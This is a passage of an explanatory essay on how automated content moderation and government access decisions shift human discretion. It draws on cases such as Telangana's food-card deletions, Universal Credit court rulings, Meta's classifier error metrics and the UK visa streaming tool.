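# Restoring human discretion in automated content moderation and access decisions

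## What is discretion, and where does it go when decisions are automated?

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts that break a platform's rules and remove or restrict them, often before a person has reviewed them. Governments and companies use similar software for access decisions, which allow, limit or refuse a person's use of a service, benefit, account or system. Visa refusals and account suspensions are both access decisions.

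Software that automates decisions changes who holds discretion, meaning the authority to choose among several permitted outcomes in light of the particular case. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can choose between a ticket and a warning, but a camera that triggers a fixed fine leaves no room for that choice. Human review, written reasons, appeals and professional overrides are attempts to restore some discretion. To judge them, it helps to know how much discretion officials had before automation, how well they used it, and what happened to it afterward.

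### A removed post and a refused benefit

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), removed the post automatically. The case went to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions and can overturn them. The Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains what went wrong.

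A rule specifies the outcome for a described kind of case. Facebook's written rule banned uncovered female nipples, with an express exception for breast cancer awareness. To enforce it, the company used a classifier, a program that assigns a case to a category, usually by giving it a score. If a classifier gives scores, its operator must also pick a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Facebook's classifier detected nudity in a photo, which made removal the default, the outcome that follows unless someone intervenes. The system failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese, so the exception had no effect. The Oversight Board observed that where removal is wholly automatic, content policies are "essentially embedded into code".

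The user appealed to Facebook and lost. The company restored the post only in December, after the Board had taken up the case and well after the October campaign had ended. The removal was a false positive, meaning the system acted against a post it should have left alone. Engineers later improved the detection of text about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in one 30-day period in early 2023 the change helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed. This is triage, which means sorting cases by urgency or risk to decide how much scrutiny each one gets. The figure does not show how many of those posts stayed up.

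The refused benefit was a card that let a household in Hyderabad, India, buy rice at about a fortieth of the market price. Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, belonged to a household that had long held one. The state of Telangana cancelled the card in 2016 and rejected her renewal application in 2021, on the ground that the family owned a car. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that a system called Samagra Vedika, which combines records from as many as 30 government databases, had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

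This case has all the same parts. The rule bars families with a four-wheeled vehicle. Because databases record names and addresses differently, the program uses a threshold for how close a match must be. A match makes refusal the default. Telangana allowed an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation or default, but officials had to supply reasons and evidence to depart from the system and not to agree with it. Bee traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials conceded the mistake, then turned her down again, saying that her family earned too much, which the investigation found to be untrue.

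In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in the field all 1.9 million cards it had deleted since 2016. By July of that year officials had processed 205,734 applications for verification and approved 15,471 of them (7.5%), restoring those cards. The state had earlier said that it attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 7.5% covers only people who applied and whose cases officials had reached.

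### Frontline officials as makers of policy

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave good reasons to doubt that someone like Bee would have had a careful hearing before the software. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He called them street-level bureaucrats, and argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure effectively become public policy, so the legislature makes only part of it.

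In one of his examples, the way agencies administer welfare tends to reduce the number of people who seek help, even though welfare workers do not usually discourage people openly from applying. The explanation therefore has to lie in what workers do each day and the pressures on them.

The main pressure is volume. Teachers are trained to respond to each child and believe they should, but a large class forces them to develop techniques for handling children as a group. Police officers learn to recognise types of confrontation and process them by category. In Lipsky's account, officials at best find forms of mass processing that treat the public more or less fairly, and at worst fall into favouritism, stereotyping and routines that serve themselves or the agency. People who depend on public services can seldom go elsewhere, and those who demand their rights risk annoying the official who decides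 their case.

Lipsky therefore describes discretion as unavoidable in this work, but he does not claim that officials use it well. He saw further automation as one option for governments under budget pressure, but doubted that it could go far in teaching, nursing, policing or judging. He wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", though it soon did so for one large class of public decisions.

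### From the street to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied the "decision-making factories" of the Dutch state, the agencies that apply a legal framework to thousands of individual cases, and distinguished three forms of organisation among them. They made no claim about schools, hospitals or police patrols.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
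|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Record data | Assess cases | Run the whole process and the contact with citizens |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects or complains |
| Staff at the core | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Law | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying it out |

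Student grants went through the whole sequence. Officials originally decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. The ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right. Officials could award a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree.

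Computers came in the mid-1960s and were first used to store information and print decisions. But automating one step of a process means standardising the steps before it. A template for decision letters requires fixed categories of decision. Fixed categories allow a standard method of assessment, which needs only certain facts, so the agency can standardise how it collects them too. By the early 1980s, officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but Bovens and Zouridis report that in practice they merely pressed a button to accept. This is understandable, because an officer who has only the standardised facts has little basis for a different answer.

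In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the allocating officers. The processors typed in the forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. After another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, links to the tax authorities and municipalities supplied much of the rest, and the form processors began to disappear too.

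Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 the Netherlands enforced traffic rules under criminal law. A police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning. If the driver did not pay the fine, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could lower the amount or drop the matter, and the case could then go to a judge. They could consider all the circumstances, including why the driver was speeding, whether it had happened before, and whether anyone had been in danger. The 1990 reform moved these offences into administrative law. Cameras now photographed the licence plate, and a new central collection agency, the CJIB, turned the files into fines without human intervention. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances.

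Under the old system, a driver who could show convincingly that a road sign had been missing might get a reduced fine from the prosecutor. Under the new one, the driver could still appeal to the prosecutor, who would be the first official to look at the case. But this human review could not lead to a reduction on that ground, because the law no longer permitted one and the agency had no means of making one.

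A change in the law closed off the reduction, so the software is not solely to blame. Bovens and Zouridis describe how law and computers reinforce each other. Laws with an if/then structure are easy to program, whereas laws that only list interests for an official to weigh are hard. Once an agency has its software, it has a reason to want more laws that are easy to program.

### The discretion of designers

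Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from officials at the counter to the people who design the system. Statutes contain vague terms that a program has to define precisely. System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts choose those definitions, decide how the steps of a process fit together, and settle which databases to connect. They now make policy in Lipsky's sense, although they never meet a citizen. In the student grant system, for example, the designers built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the algorithm, and the administrative court rejected that reading. The algorithm applied the mistake to everyone, whereas an official with the same mistaken view would have misjudged only their own cases.

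Automation moves only part of this discretion to system designers. Designers do choose among permitted outcomes, but they choose in advance and for whole categories of cases. Bovens and Zouridis call this work a form of legislation. Designers therefore gain the power to shape policy, but the power to respond to an individual's circumstances is lost unless someone deliberately provides for it elsewhere.

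They accordingly see two dangers. The first is political and concerns who checks the designers and whom the designers answer to. The second is what they call digital rigidity. Arbitrary decisions used to come from officials who were partial, but they can now come from a program that leaves out facts that matter to justice in the case at hand.

Their remedies match these dangers fairly closely. To keep the designers in check, they propose supervision of information technology. A review of each new set of rules would show in advance what choices are involved in turning it into software, agencies would report on their systems every year, and an audit office or a separate authority might carry out inspections. Decision trees, electronic forms and checklists would also go online, so that citizens could check how the agency reached a result and challenge it in court. To counter rigidity, they propose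 hardship clauses, legal provisions that allow exceptions to a rule when its result would be unfair in a particular case. Customer panels would help to find faults in the system, and a citizen's charter could guarantee that a staff member will assess a person's individual situation on request. They accept that a large welfare state can no longer justify every decision to the person concerned, and they rely on openness about the system to make up for part of the loss.

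Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in automation. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, published in 2000, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level bureaucracy, in which a computer proposes the answer and a person is nominally in charge, might be the worst of the three arrangements.

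### The thesis revised

Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with the legal scholar Marlies van Eck in *Automated Discretion* (2020), which keeps the central claim but revises the account of who holds the new discretion. Some of the revisions make the earlier remedies look weaker.

By 2014, Dutch agencies had linked their automated decisions into chains. Computers made 77% of child benefit decisions that year, using birth data from the municipalities, and passed the results to another agency, whose computers began preparing a means-tested supplement. The tax administration's computers decided about 90% of some 11 million annual returns, and the income they established went into a national database for other agencies to use. A mistake at one agency can therefore determine a decision at another. It can also be hard to correct, because some of the systems could not delete a standardised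 decision code after an agency withdrew the decision, and could only attach a note that the code was inaccurate.

Programmers had added to the old applications for years, and the decision rules had become almost impossible to trace. Even IT experts could not separate the rules from the surrounding process. This makes the proposal to publish the decision trees hard to carry out, because an agency would first have to identify its rules.

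After several expensive failures with very large systems, agencies had also begun to develop software through small, continual improvements. A review held only when parliament passes a new law would miss most of these changes. At the fines agency, developers in a separate building near the main operation proposed new applications to management. They had no formal power to decide, but they steered much of what the agency built. Data analysts had meanwhile gained discretion too. They search the records for patterns that suggest fraud, or for taxpayers who can safely skip a check, and they devise "nudges" to influence how citizens behave.

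In the later chapter, Zouridis and colleagues soften the thesis on one point, accepting that some frontline discretion survives because staff still control what they enter into the system in complicated areas of law. The 2002 description of a system with no human discretion in execution was therefore too simple. They cite a study of inspectors who behaved strategically to protect their freedom of judgement, and another, by Jorna and Wagenaar, which concluded that automation hides discretion at the operational level rather than relocating it.

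Where staff still make decisions, the system increasingly selects their cases. Fraud-risk rules picked out the tax returns that an official would examine by hand. For child benefit, staff handled possible frauds and cases that lacked data, such as those with an international element. This matters for every kind of human review, because cases go to a person when they look suspicious or when the program cannot compute an answer. If the program computes an unfair answer with high confidence, the case looks easy and the decision takes effect without human review, as happened with the breast cancer post.

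Zouridis and colleagues also see gains from automation. Decisions arrive much faster and with less paperwork, and the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect who gets a benefit. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve what the developers and analysts propose. According to the chapter, nobody had yet studied how much control this gives them in practice.

### The case for rules and the case for discretion

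The Dutch grants office uses a fixed formula, so whether a student can sew makes no difference. Rules treat like cases alike, let people work out in advance what they will receive, and protect them from officials' whims. The head of Telangana's IT department defended Samagra Vedika on these grounds, telling the investigators that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption. That is a serious argument, and the investigation itself notes that corrupt officials had diverted subsidies. But consistency does not guarantee equal effects. Facebook's rule treated male and female nipples differently, and the Oversight Board pointed out that errors in enforcing it therefore fell disproportionately on women.

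Two English cases about Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, test the limits of the argument for rules. The system calculates each award automatically from the wages a person receives in a monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, was normally paid on the last working day of the month, and her assessment period began on the last day of the month. When the last day fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so two salaries landed in one period and none in the next. Her benefit fluctuated sharply, and she permanently lost money because in the month without wages she could not use the allowance that lets claimants keep some earnings before the benefit falls. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the government argued that an automated calculation for millions of people needs clear inputs, without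 anyone judging which month a salary belongs to. The commentary *Fatally upsetting the computer* notes that the government accepted that the effect was "arbitrary" and served no policy aim.

The government lost that case, but the next year it won one that looks very similar. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage caring for her grandmother, which should have been just enough to exempt her from a cap on benefits. But she was paid every four weeks, and the exemption depended on what she received in a calendar month. Four weeks' work at £8.21 an hour brought in about £525, and the monthly threshold was about £569. She fell about £44 short in eleven months out of twelve, which cost her around £490 a month.

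A High Court judge found this irrational. Three Court of Appeal judges disagreed in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). Lord Justice Underhill wrote that a workable scheme of this complexity may need "bright-line" rules, and that these will sometimes produce hard results. He distinguished Johnson's case because non-banking days are wholly predictable and programmers could allow for them, whereas Pantellerisco's problem arose from a basic feature of the scheme. The court was deciding only whether the regulations were lawful, and said it very much hoped the department would find a solution.

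The remedy in Johnson was a better rule and involved no discretion. A better rule is also enough for many other misfits once somebody has noticed them. The argument for discretion rests on the ones that nobody has noticed yet. Underhill conceded that there is a limit to how far anyone can anticipate every effect of a highly complex scheme. The department focused on the four-weekly problem only after campaigners raised it, when claimants had already been losing money. An official with authority to depart from the threshold could have helped Pantellerisco in the first month.

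Officials who have the authority to depart from a rule must be able to use it in practice. Administrative law in many countries forbids them to apply a policy so rigidly that they never use their discretion, which is known as fettering. Whether people who override an automated system make better decisions than it does has to be tested by experiment. A hardship clause is a partial compromise between fixed rules and discretion, since it normally lets an official depart from the rule only in the citizen's favour. An official could not use it to take away a student's grant because the student owns a car, for example, but it would still favour people who know they can ask for an exception.

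## How do classifiers and triage rules limit the outcomes a case can reach?

A designer who sets a system's rules in advance also determines which results it can produce. Suppose a woman in Athens posts a video on Facebook of a stranger on a bus shouting racist abuse at her brother, with a caption condemning the stranger. Her post should stay up if the rules forbid hateful abuse but let people share it to condemn it.

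Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the steps such a post goes through. Meta publishes the report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms.

### One post, step by step

Matching software compares the video with a list of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) explains that platforms convert an image or video into a hash, a string of letters and digits that works like a fingerprint, so they can recognise copies without storing the original. Meta typically removes anything identical or nearly identical to an item on its list. If the stranger's friends had already posted the clip to celebrate the abuse, and Meta had removed it, the woman's copy could match theirs and be removed too.

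If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a particular policy. Depending on the result, the software typically leaves the post alone, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or removes it, but it can also send the post to a person. In the hate speech classifiers Kayyali describes, posts with moderately high scores go to a human reviewer, and only those with very high scores are removed automatically.

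Software ranks the queue of posts that need review by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. A reviewer who decides against a post labels it with the policy it broke, and Meta uses these labels to train its classifiers further. The penalty may be removal, lower visibility, loss of advertising income or loss of the account.

The system can mishandle the woman's post at five points. It may not record the fact that matters, or may have no category for it. The threshold may be too low, the right action may not exist, and the routing may never send the post to a person.

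### Facts and categories

Meta's software works on web addresses, text, images, audio and video, but much of a post's meaning depends on other facts, such as who posted it, where and why. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, gives the example of the "OK" hand sign, which expresses approval in the United States and is offensive in Brazil. A system that does not record the country has to treat both uses alike.

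Platforms mostly treat countries alike. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms made over four months in 2023 and 2024. The platforms applied 99% of them uniformly across the European Economic Area. Automated decisions tended to be faster and more uniform, while manual ones were slower and more often specific to a territory. Platforms mostly enforce their own rules, which they write for many countries at once, so this uniformity doesn't prove that they overlooked local differences. The European Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions and did not concern content reported as illegal.

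Missing facts cause the most trouble when the same footage can serve opposite purposes, as when a film of an atrocity could be uploaded by either a perpetrator or a witness. Google concedes in its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) that algorithms cannot always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage, or hate speech from provocative comedy. Kayyali reports that when Google began using machine learning against extremist videos in 2017, human rights groups saw their evidence disappear from YouTube and other platforms. A project of the Syrian Archive, which preserves such evidence, later helped restore more than 650,000 items.

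A recorded fact is still useless if the system has no category for it. Google exempts some educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material from its rules and trains reviewers to recognise it. A classifier can apply such an exemption only if its designers have built it in and the software recognises the posts that qualify. Facebook's software failed to recognise that the breast cancer post from Brazil qualified.

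Categories also reflect the choices of whoever drew them up. According to Kayyali, the large platforms trained their terrorism classifiers on US-designated terrorist organisations, a list that did not include far-right groups. Arabic speakers also complained about the moderation of "shaheed", which has several meanings but is often translated as "martyr". Meta told the Oversight Board that the word was the most moderated on its platforms.

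### Why identical cases get identical treatment

Suppose 100 posts have the same recorded features. Seventy of them are abusive, and the other 30 repeat the abuse to condemn it. The classifier calculates its score from those features alone, so all 100 posts get the same score and fall on the same side of any threshold. The system gets 30 wrong if it removes them all and 70 wrong if it leaves them all up, so any fixed rule based on those features gets at least 30 wrong.

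Removing posts at random does not help either. If the system removes each post with probability *q*, the expected number of errors is 30*q* + 70(1 − *q*), or 70 − 40*q*. This is lowest when *q* is 1, which means removing every post and making 30 errors. Removing a random 70% of the posts, to match the true share of abuse, would produce 42 errors on average.

More training data would give a better estimate of the 70%, but the 30 errors would remain. A more powerful model might make fewer errors by extracting more from what the system records, such as the tone of a caption, and using it to separate the 100 posts into different groups. The same argument would still apply within any group of posts with identical features.

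Removing a post that condemns abuse may not do the same harm as leaving an abusive post up. If it does *c* times as much, removing every post does 30*c* units of harm and leaving every post up does 70, so leaving them up is better once *c* exceeds about 2.3. Even the best available rule therefore depends on someone's view of how the two harms compare. It also makes only one kind of error. If the platform removes every post, all 30 people who condemned the abuse have their posts taken down.

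A human reviewer can do better than the software only with more information. A reviewer who sees the bus video without its caption has to guess, much like the Dutch grant officers who had only the standardised facts. Extra context does not settle every case, because people also disagree about whether something is satire or an insult.

### Thresholds and the menu of actions

Raising a threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, which are cases where the system should have acted but didn't. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". For less severe violations, the company would wait for a user's report before acting.

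Meta later reported making fewer mistakes, but it is harder to tell how much more harmful material stayed up as a result. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), nudity, violent content and bullying all became more prevalent on Facebook that quarter. Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence.

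Even a perfectly accurate classifier cannot produce an outcome that the platform doesn't offer. For example, some classifiers can place a warning screen over a graphic video, so that users must click to see it. If a screen would be the best outcome for a video without gore, but the platform offers screens only for gore, the video must either stay up without one or come down.

Intermediate outcomes such as demotion appear to matter in some content categories and hardly at all in others. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook reported demoting 284,781 items of violent and graphic content and removing 26,177. For violence and incitement, it reported demoting 5,635 items and removing 682,851. For whole accounts, there may be no penalty between a warning and a ban.

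### Whether a person ever looks

A post that scores above the threshold for automatic removal never joins the queue for review. The score describes a group of similar posts and may be accurate for that group. If 97 of every 100 posts with certain features are abusive, a well-calibrated classifier gives all 100 a score of 97%. If that score is above the threshold, the system removes the three innocent posts along with the abusive ones.

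How a case arrives also affects whether a person reviews it. Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. Meta states that people at Facebook review all of these notices except duplicates, which receive the original human decision. Google processed 616,632 of 935,387 notices about Maps (66%) and 221,631 of 741,820 about YouTube (30%) with no human involvement. On Facebook, a person reviews the notice if a man reports the bus video as illegal, but may never review the woman's post if a classifier removes it and she does not appeal.

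Even within the queue, ranking posts by severity and virality puts a mild case with a small audience near the bottom. Reviewers have limited time, and deciding which cases deserve it is difficult.

Routing also affects which mistakes engineers learn about. Before Meta launches a new tool, it logs what the tool would have done to current content and has human reviewers check the results. This can catch errors that nobody would have complained about. After the launch, Meta monitors the number of actions and appeals and how often appeals succeed, and engineers may investigate if these look abnormal. Mistakes against people who seldom appeal would barely change those numbers. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, which is a better way to find such mistakes.

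### How a small error rate produces many errors

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts, of which 0.5%, or 50,000, break its rules. Its system flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the posts that follow the rules. The platform removes everything flagged, so 45,000 posts come down correctly and 49,750 come down wrongly. More than half of the removals are mistakes, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent post in 200, because innocent posts outnumber rule-breaking ones by 199 to 1.

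Kayyali distinguishes three measures of such a system, any of which a platform might loosely call its accuracy:

- *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches, here 90%.
- *Precision* is the share of its removals that are correct, here 47.5%.
- *Accuracy*, in the strict sense, is the share of all its decisions that are correct, including every decision to leave an innocent post alone. Here it is 99.45%.

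Suppose the engineers raise the threshold, so that the system catches only 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent posts. It now removes 30,000 posts correctly and 9,950 wrongly, which raises its precision to 75%. But 20,000 violations stay up, compared with 5,000 before.

At the original threshold, if 5% of the wrongly flagged users appeal and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, about 2,490 posts are restored. The other 47,260 or so, 95% of the wrongful removals, still stand. Better appeal decisions could not reduce that number, since every appeal is already decided correctly.

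The platform was wrong in 52.5% of its removals. If users appeal only 5% of those wrongful removals and win every time, the platform restores 2.6% of what it removed, which is one-twentieth of its true error rate. The success rate of appeals is also an unreliable measure of error, since in this scenario it is 100%. If users also appeal 5% of the correct removals and lose, the success rate falls to 52.5%, which matches the true error rate only because users appeal both kinds of removal equally often.

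### How much the platforms automate

Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of organic (unpaid) content in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software made 19.3 million of those removals, or 81%. The automated share varied widely by type of violation, from 99% for spam and 94% for adult nudity and sexual activity to 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Spam made up nearly half of all removals, and without it the automated share drops to 66%. If Facebook removed the bus video as hateful conduct, there is about an even chance that software made the decision.

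TikTok relies more heavily on automation. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). The company had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024.

These shares depend on what a company counts as automated. When matching software removes a copy of a video that a reviewer has already judged, the removal is automatic but repeats a human decision about the video, though not about the person who posted the copy.

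Companies also report automation differently in different places. Under the DSA, a platform must give the affected user a statement of reasons, which explains its decision and the grounds and facts behind it, and must send a version to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025 with the reports published by the eight platforms that submitted them. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single database entry as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X acted on practically all of the content the day it was created. TikTok's automation figures were fairly consistent between the two sources. The published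 shares are good evidence that most removals are automatic, but a poor basis for ranking the companies.

### What the published error rates measure

The European Commission expects platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, but at first the platforms chose their own definitions. In September 2023, TikTok counted videos and advertisements that it reinstated after an appeal as errors, and reported an error rate of about 6%. In its next report, covering the last quarter of that year, it counted enforcement decisions that it overturned, and reported a rate of 1.4%. By the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) was reporting an accuracy rate of 99.2%.

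Common templates then came into force, and the reports for the second half of 2025 had to include accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall results. The YouTube row excludes advertisements, which the company reported separately.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
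| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

TikTok's accuracy is 7 points lower here than in its previous report, but the drop is not evidence that its system got worse. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions proved correct, which is the precision figure.

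Automation can have high accuracy and still miss many violations. If the three figures in YouTube's row describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules and automation caught almost none of them. A system that never removed anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, but its recall is 52%, so its automation missed nearly half of the violations in the measure.

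The platforms also seem to have measured different things. TikTok's figures are consistent only if about 96% of the posts it counted broke the rules, which suggests that it counted posts it already suspected. Snapchat's figures are inconsistent, because its reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, but it reported 84%.

According to Meta's DSA report for the first half of 2025, the company later reversed 4.1% of its automated actions on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta acknowledges that some of the items it restored were not errors and that it does not restore every error, and it calls this automation overturn rate only "directionally approximate". The equivalent figure in the invented example was the misleading 2.6%.

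The company has since begun to publish a more useful number, which it calls enforcement precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, worldwide, at the end of the first half of 2026, far above the invented platform's 47.5%. To match Facebook's figure while still catching 90% of violations, the invented platform could wrongly flag only about one innocent post in 2,200.

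Roughly one removal in 11 or 12 is still a mistake. When Meta introduced the measure in 2025, it also reported the errors as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures are correct, but the second is much smaller because its denominator includes all the posts Meta took no action on. Meta counts posts in the hundreds of billions each quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Short failures are also hard to see in averages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that very briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

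Google reports a different measure for almost every service. On Google Shopping, users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google reversed its decision in 71% of the appeals it closed. Merchants with a good case have more reason to appeal, so the 71% can't be applied to all automated actions. The low appeal rate also doesn't show that the unappealed decisions were right. For YouTube, Google reported the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, which was 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2025. This rate doesn't count wrongful removals, so a platform could lower it by removing videos more aggressively, even if thousands of them broke no rules.

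Google's report has its best evaluation design for Maps, where human evaluators checked a random sample of all user contributions, whether or not anyone had complained. They agreed with the automated decision in 88% of cases. This figure measures accuracy only to the extent that the evaluators judged well and had the relevant facts.

All of these measures count a decision as an error only when it departs from the platform's own policy. If the policy has no exception for a case like the woman's, removing her post counts as correct. The statistics also omit cases where a warning screen would have been the fair result but was not an available option.

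### Languages outside the average

Kayyali argues that an average error rate is very unlikely to affect all users equally, and the figures by language support this. Facebook's automation overturn rate for organic content ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. A high rate may mean that the software makes more mistakes, that more users appeal, or that reviewers are more willing to reverse decisions. Google's accuracy figures for Maps, which were 94% in Greek and 72% in Maltese, avoid this ambiguity because they come from random samples. Google listed no Maps reviewers for Maltese or Bulgarian, yet accuracy in Bulgarian was 88%, so a shortage of reviewers cannot fully explain Maltese's lower accuracy.

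The most striking figures for any language concern Arabic and come from internal Facebook documents from 2020, which *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) traces to the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to one document, the company's terrorism-detection algorithms "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". The wording leaves the denominator unclear. It probably means that 77 of every 100 deletions were wrong, which would be a precision of 23%, since Facebook is unlikely to have deleted 77% of all peaceful posts in Arabic.

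Another leaked document described the opposite failure in Afghanistan, where automation took down only 0.2% of the hate speech and Facebook had not properly translated many of its hate speech categories into local languages. Kayyali suggests that the terrorism classifiers were probably trained on a disproportionate amount of Arabic material, which may explain why they removed so much Arabic content.

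These documents are six years old and reveal little about the classifiers Meta uses today. The DSA does not require accuracy figures for Arabic, because it requires them only for the official languages of EU member states.

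## What has automated sorting done in visas, benefits, medical cover and access to AI models?

Governments, insurers and AI companies also sort people and their requests by risk, and a mistake can leave someone without a visa, a year of benefits or weeks of nursing care. In each of the four cases below, a person kept some formal role in the decision but did not always have the time, information or legal power to reach a different result.

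### Visa applications in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications by risk, rating each one red, amber or green. According to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, from Monckton Chambers, whose barristers challenged the tool, people with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores. Officials examined their applications more intensively and sceptically, took longer to decide them, and were much more likely to refuse them.

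An applicant with a red rating could still get a visa, but was less likely to get a quick decision from an official with an open mind. The applicant could do little about this because the record of their nationality was accurate, whereas Bismillah Bee in Telangana could at least show that the car belonged to someone else.

On paper, an official decided every application, and the tool's ratings were used only to allocate the work. But the independent inspector of borders and immigration warned in 2017 that the ratings might in effect be deciding cases. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that the ratings significantly affected outcomes. His source for this is the charity that brought the case, so it isn't independent evidence.

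A higher refusal rate does not by itself show that the tool was unfair, because the red applications may have been weaker. But extra scrutiny can also raise the refusal rate, which then seems to justify the scrutiny. Foxglove, a legal non-profit that supported the challenge, argued that the tool could reinforce past bias in this way.

Suppose 5% of applications from each of two countries contain a serious flaw. Officials check the first country's applications closely and catch 90% of the flawed ones, but they catch only 40% of the second country's. They therefore refuse 4.5% of applicants from the first country and 2% from the second. If the next year's ratings use these refusal rates, the first country looks more than twice as risky, although its applications are no more likely to be flawed.

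In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove asked the High Court to find the Home Office's visa algorithm unlawful and suspend it (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). Their two grounds were discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 and irrationality (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*).

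On 3 August, before any ruling, the government wrote that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes the letter, in which the government promised to assess the effects on equality and data protection and to finish the redesign by 30 October. The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that it told reporters it did not accept JCWI's allegations.

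The challengers got the tool suspended within about two months, but no court decided whether it was lawful. The case therefore left open how much an official may rely on a risk rating before the rating effectively determines the decision.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement afterward. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials had to look for problems in high-scoring applications without being told the reason for the score.

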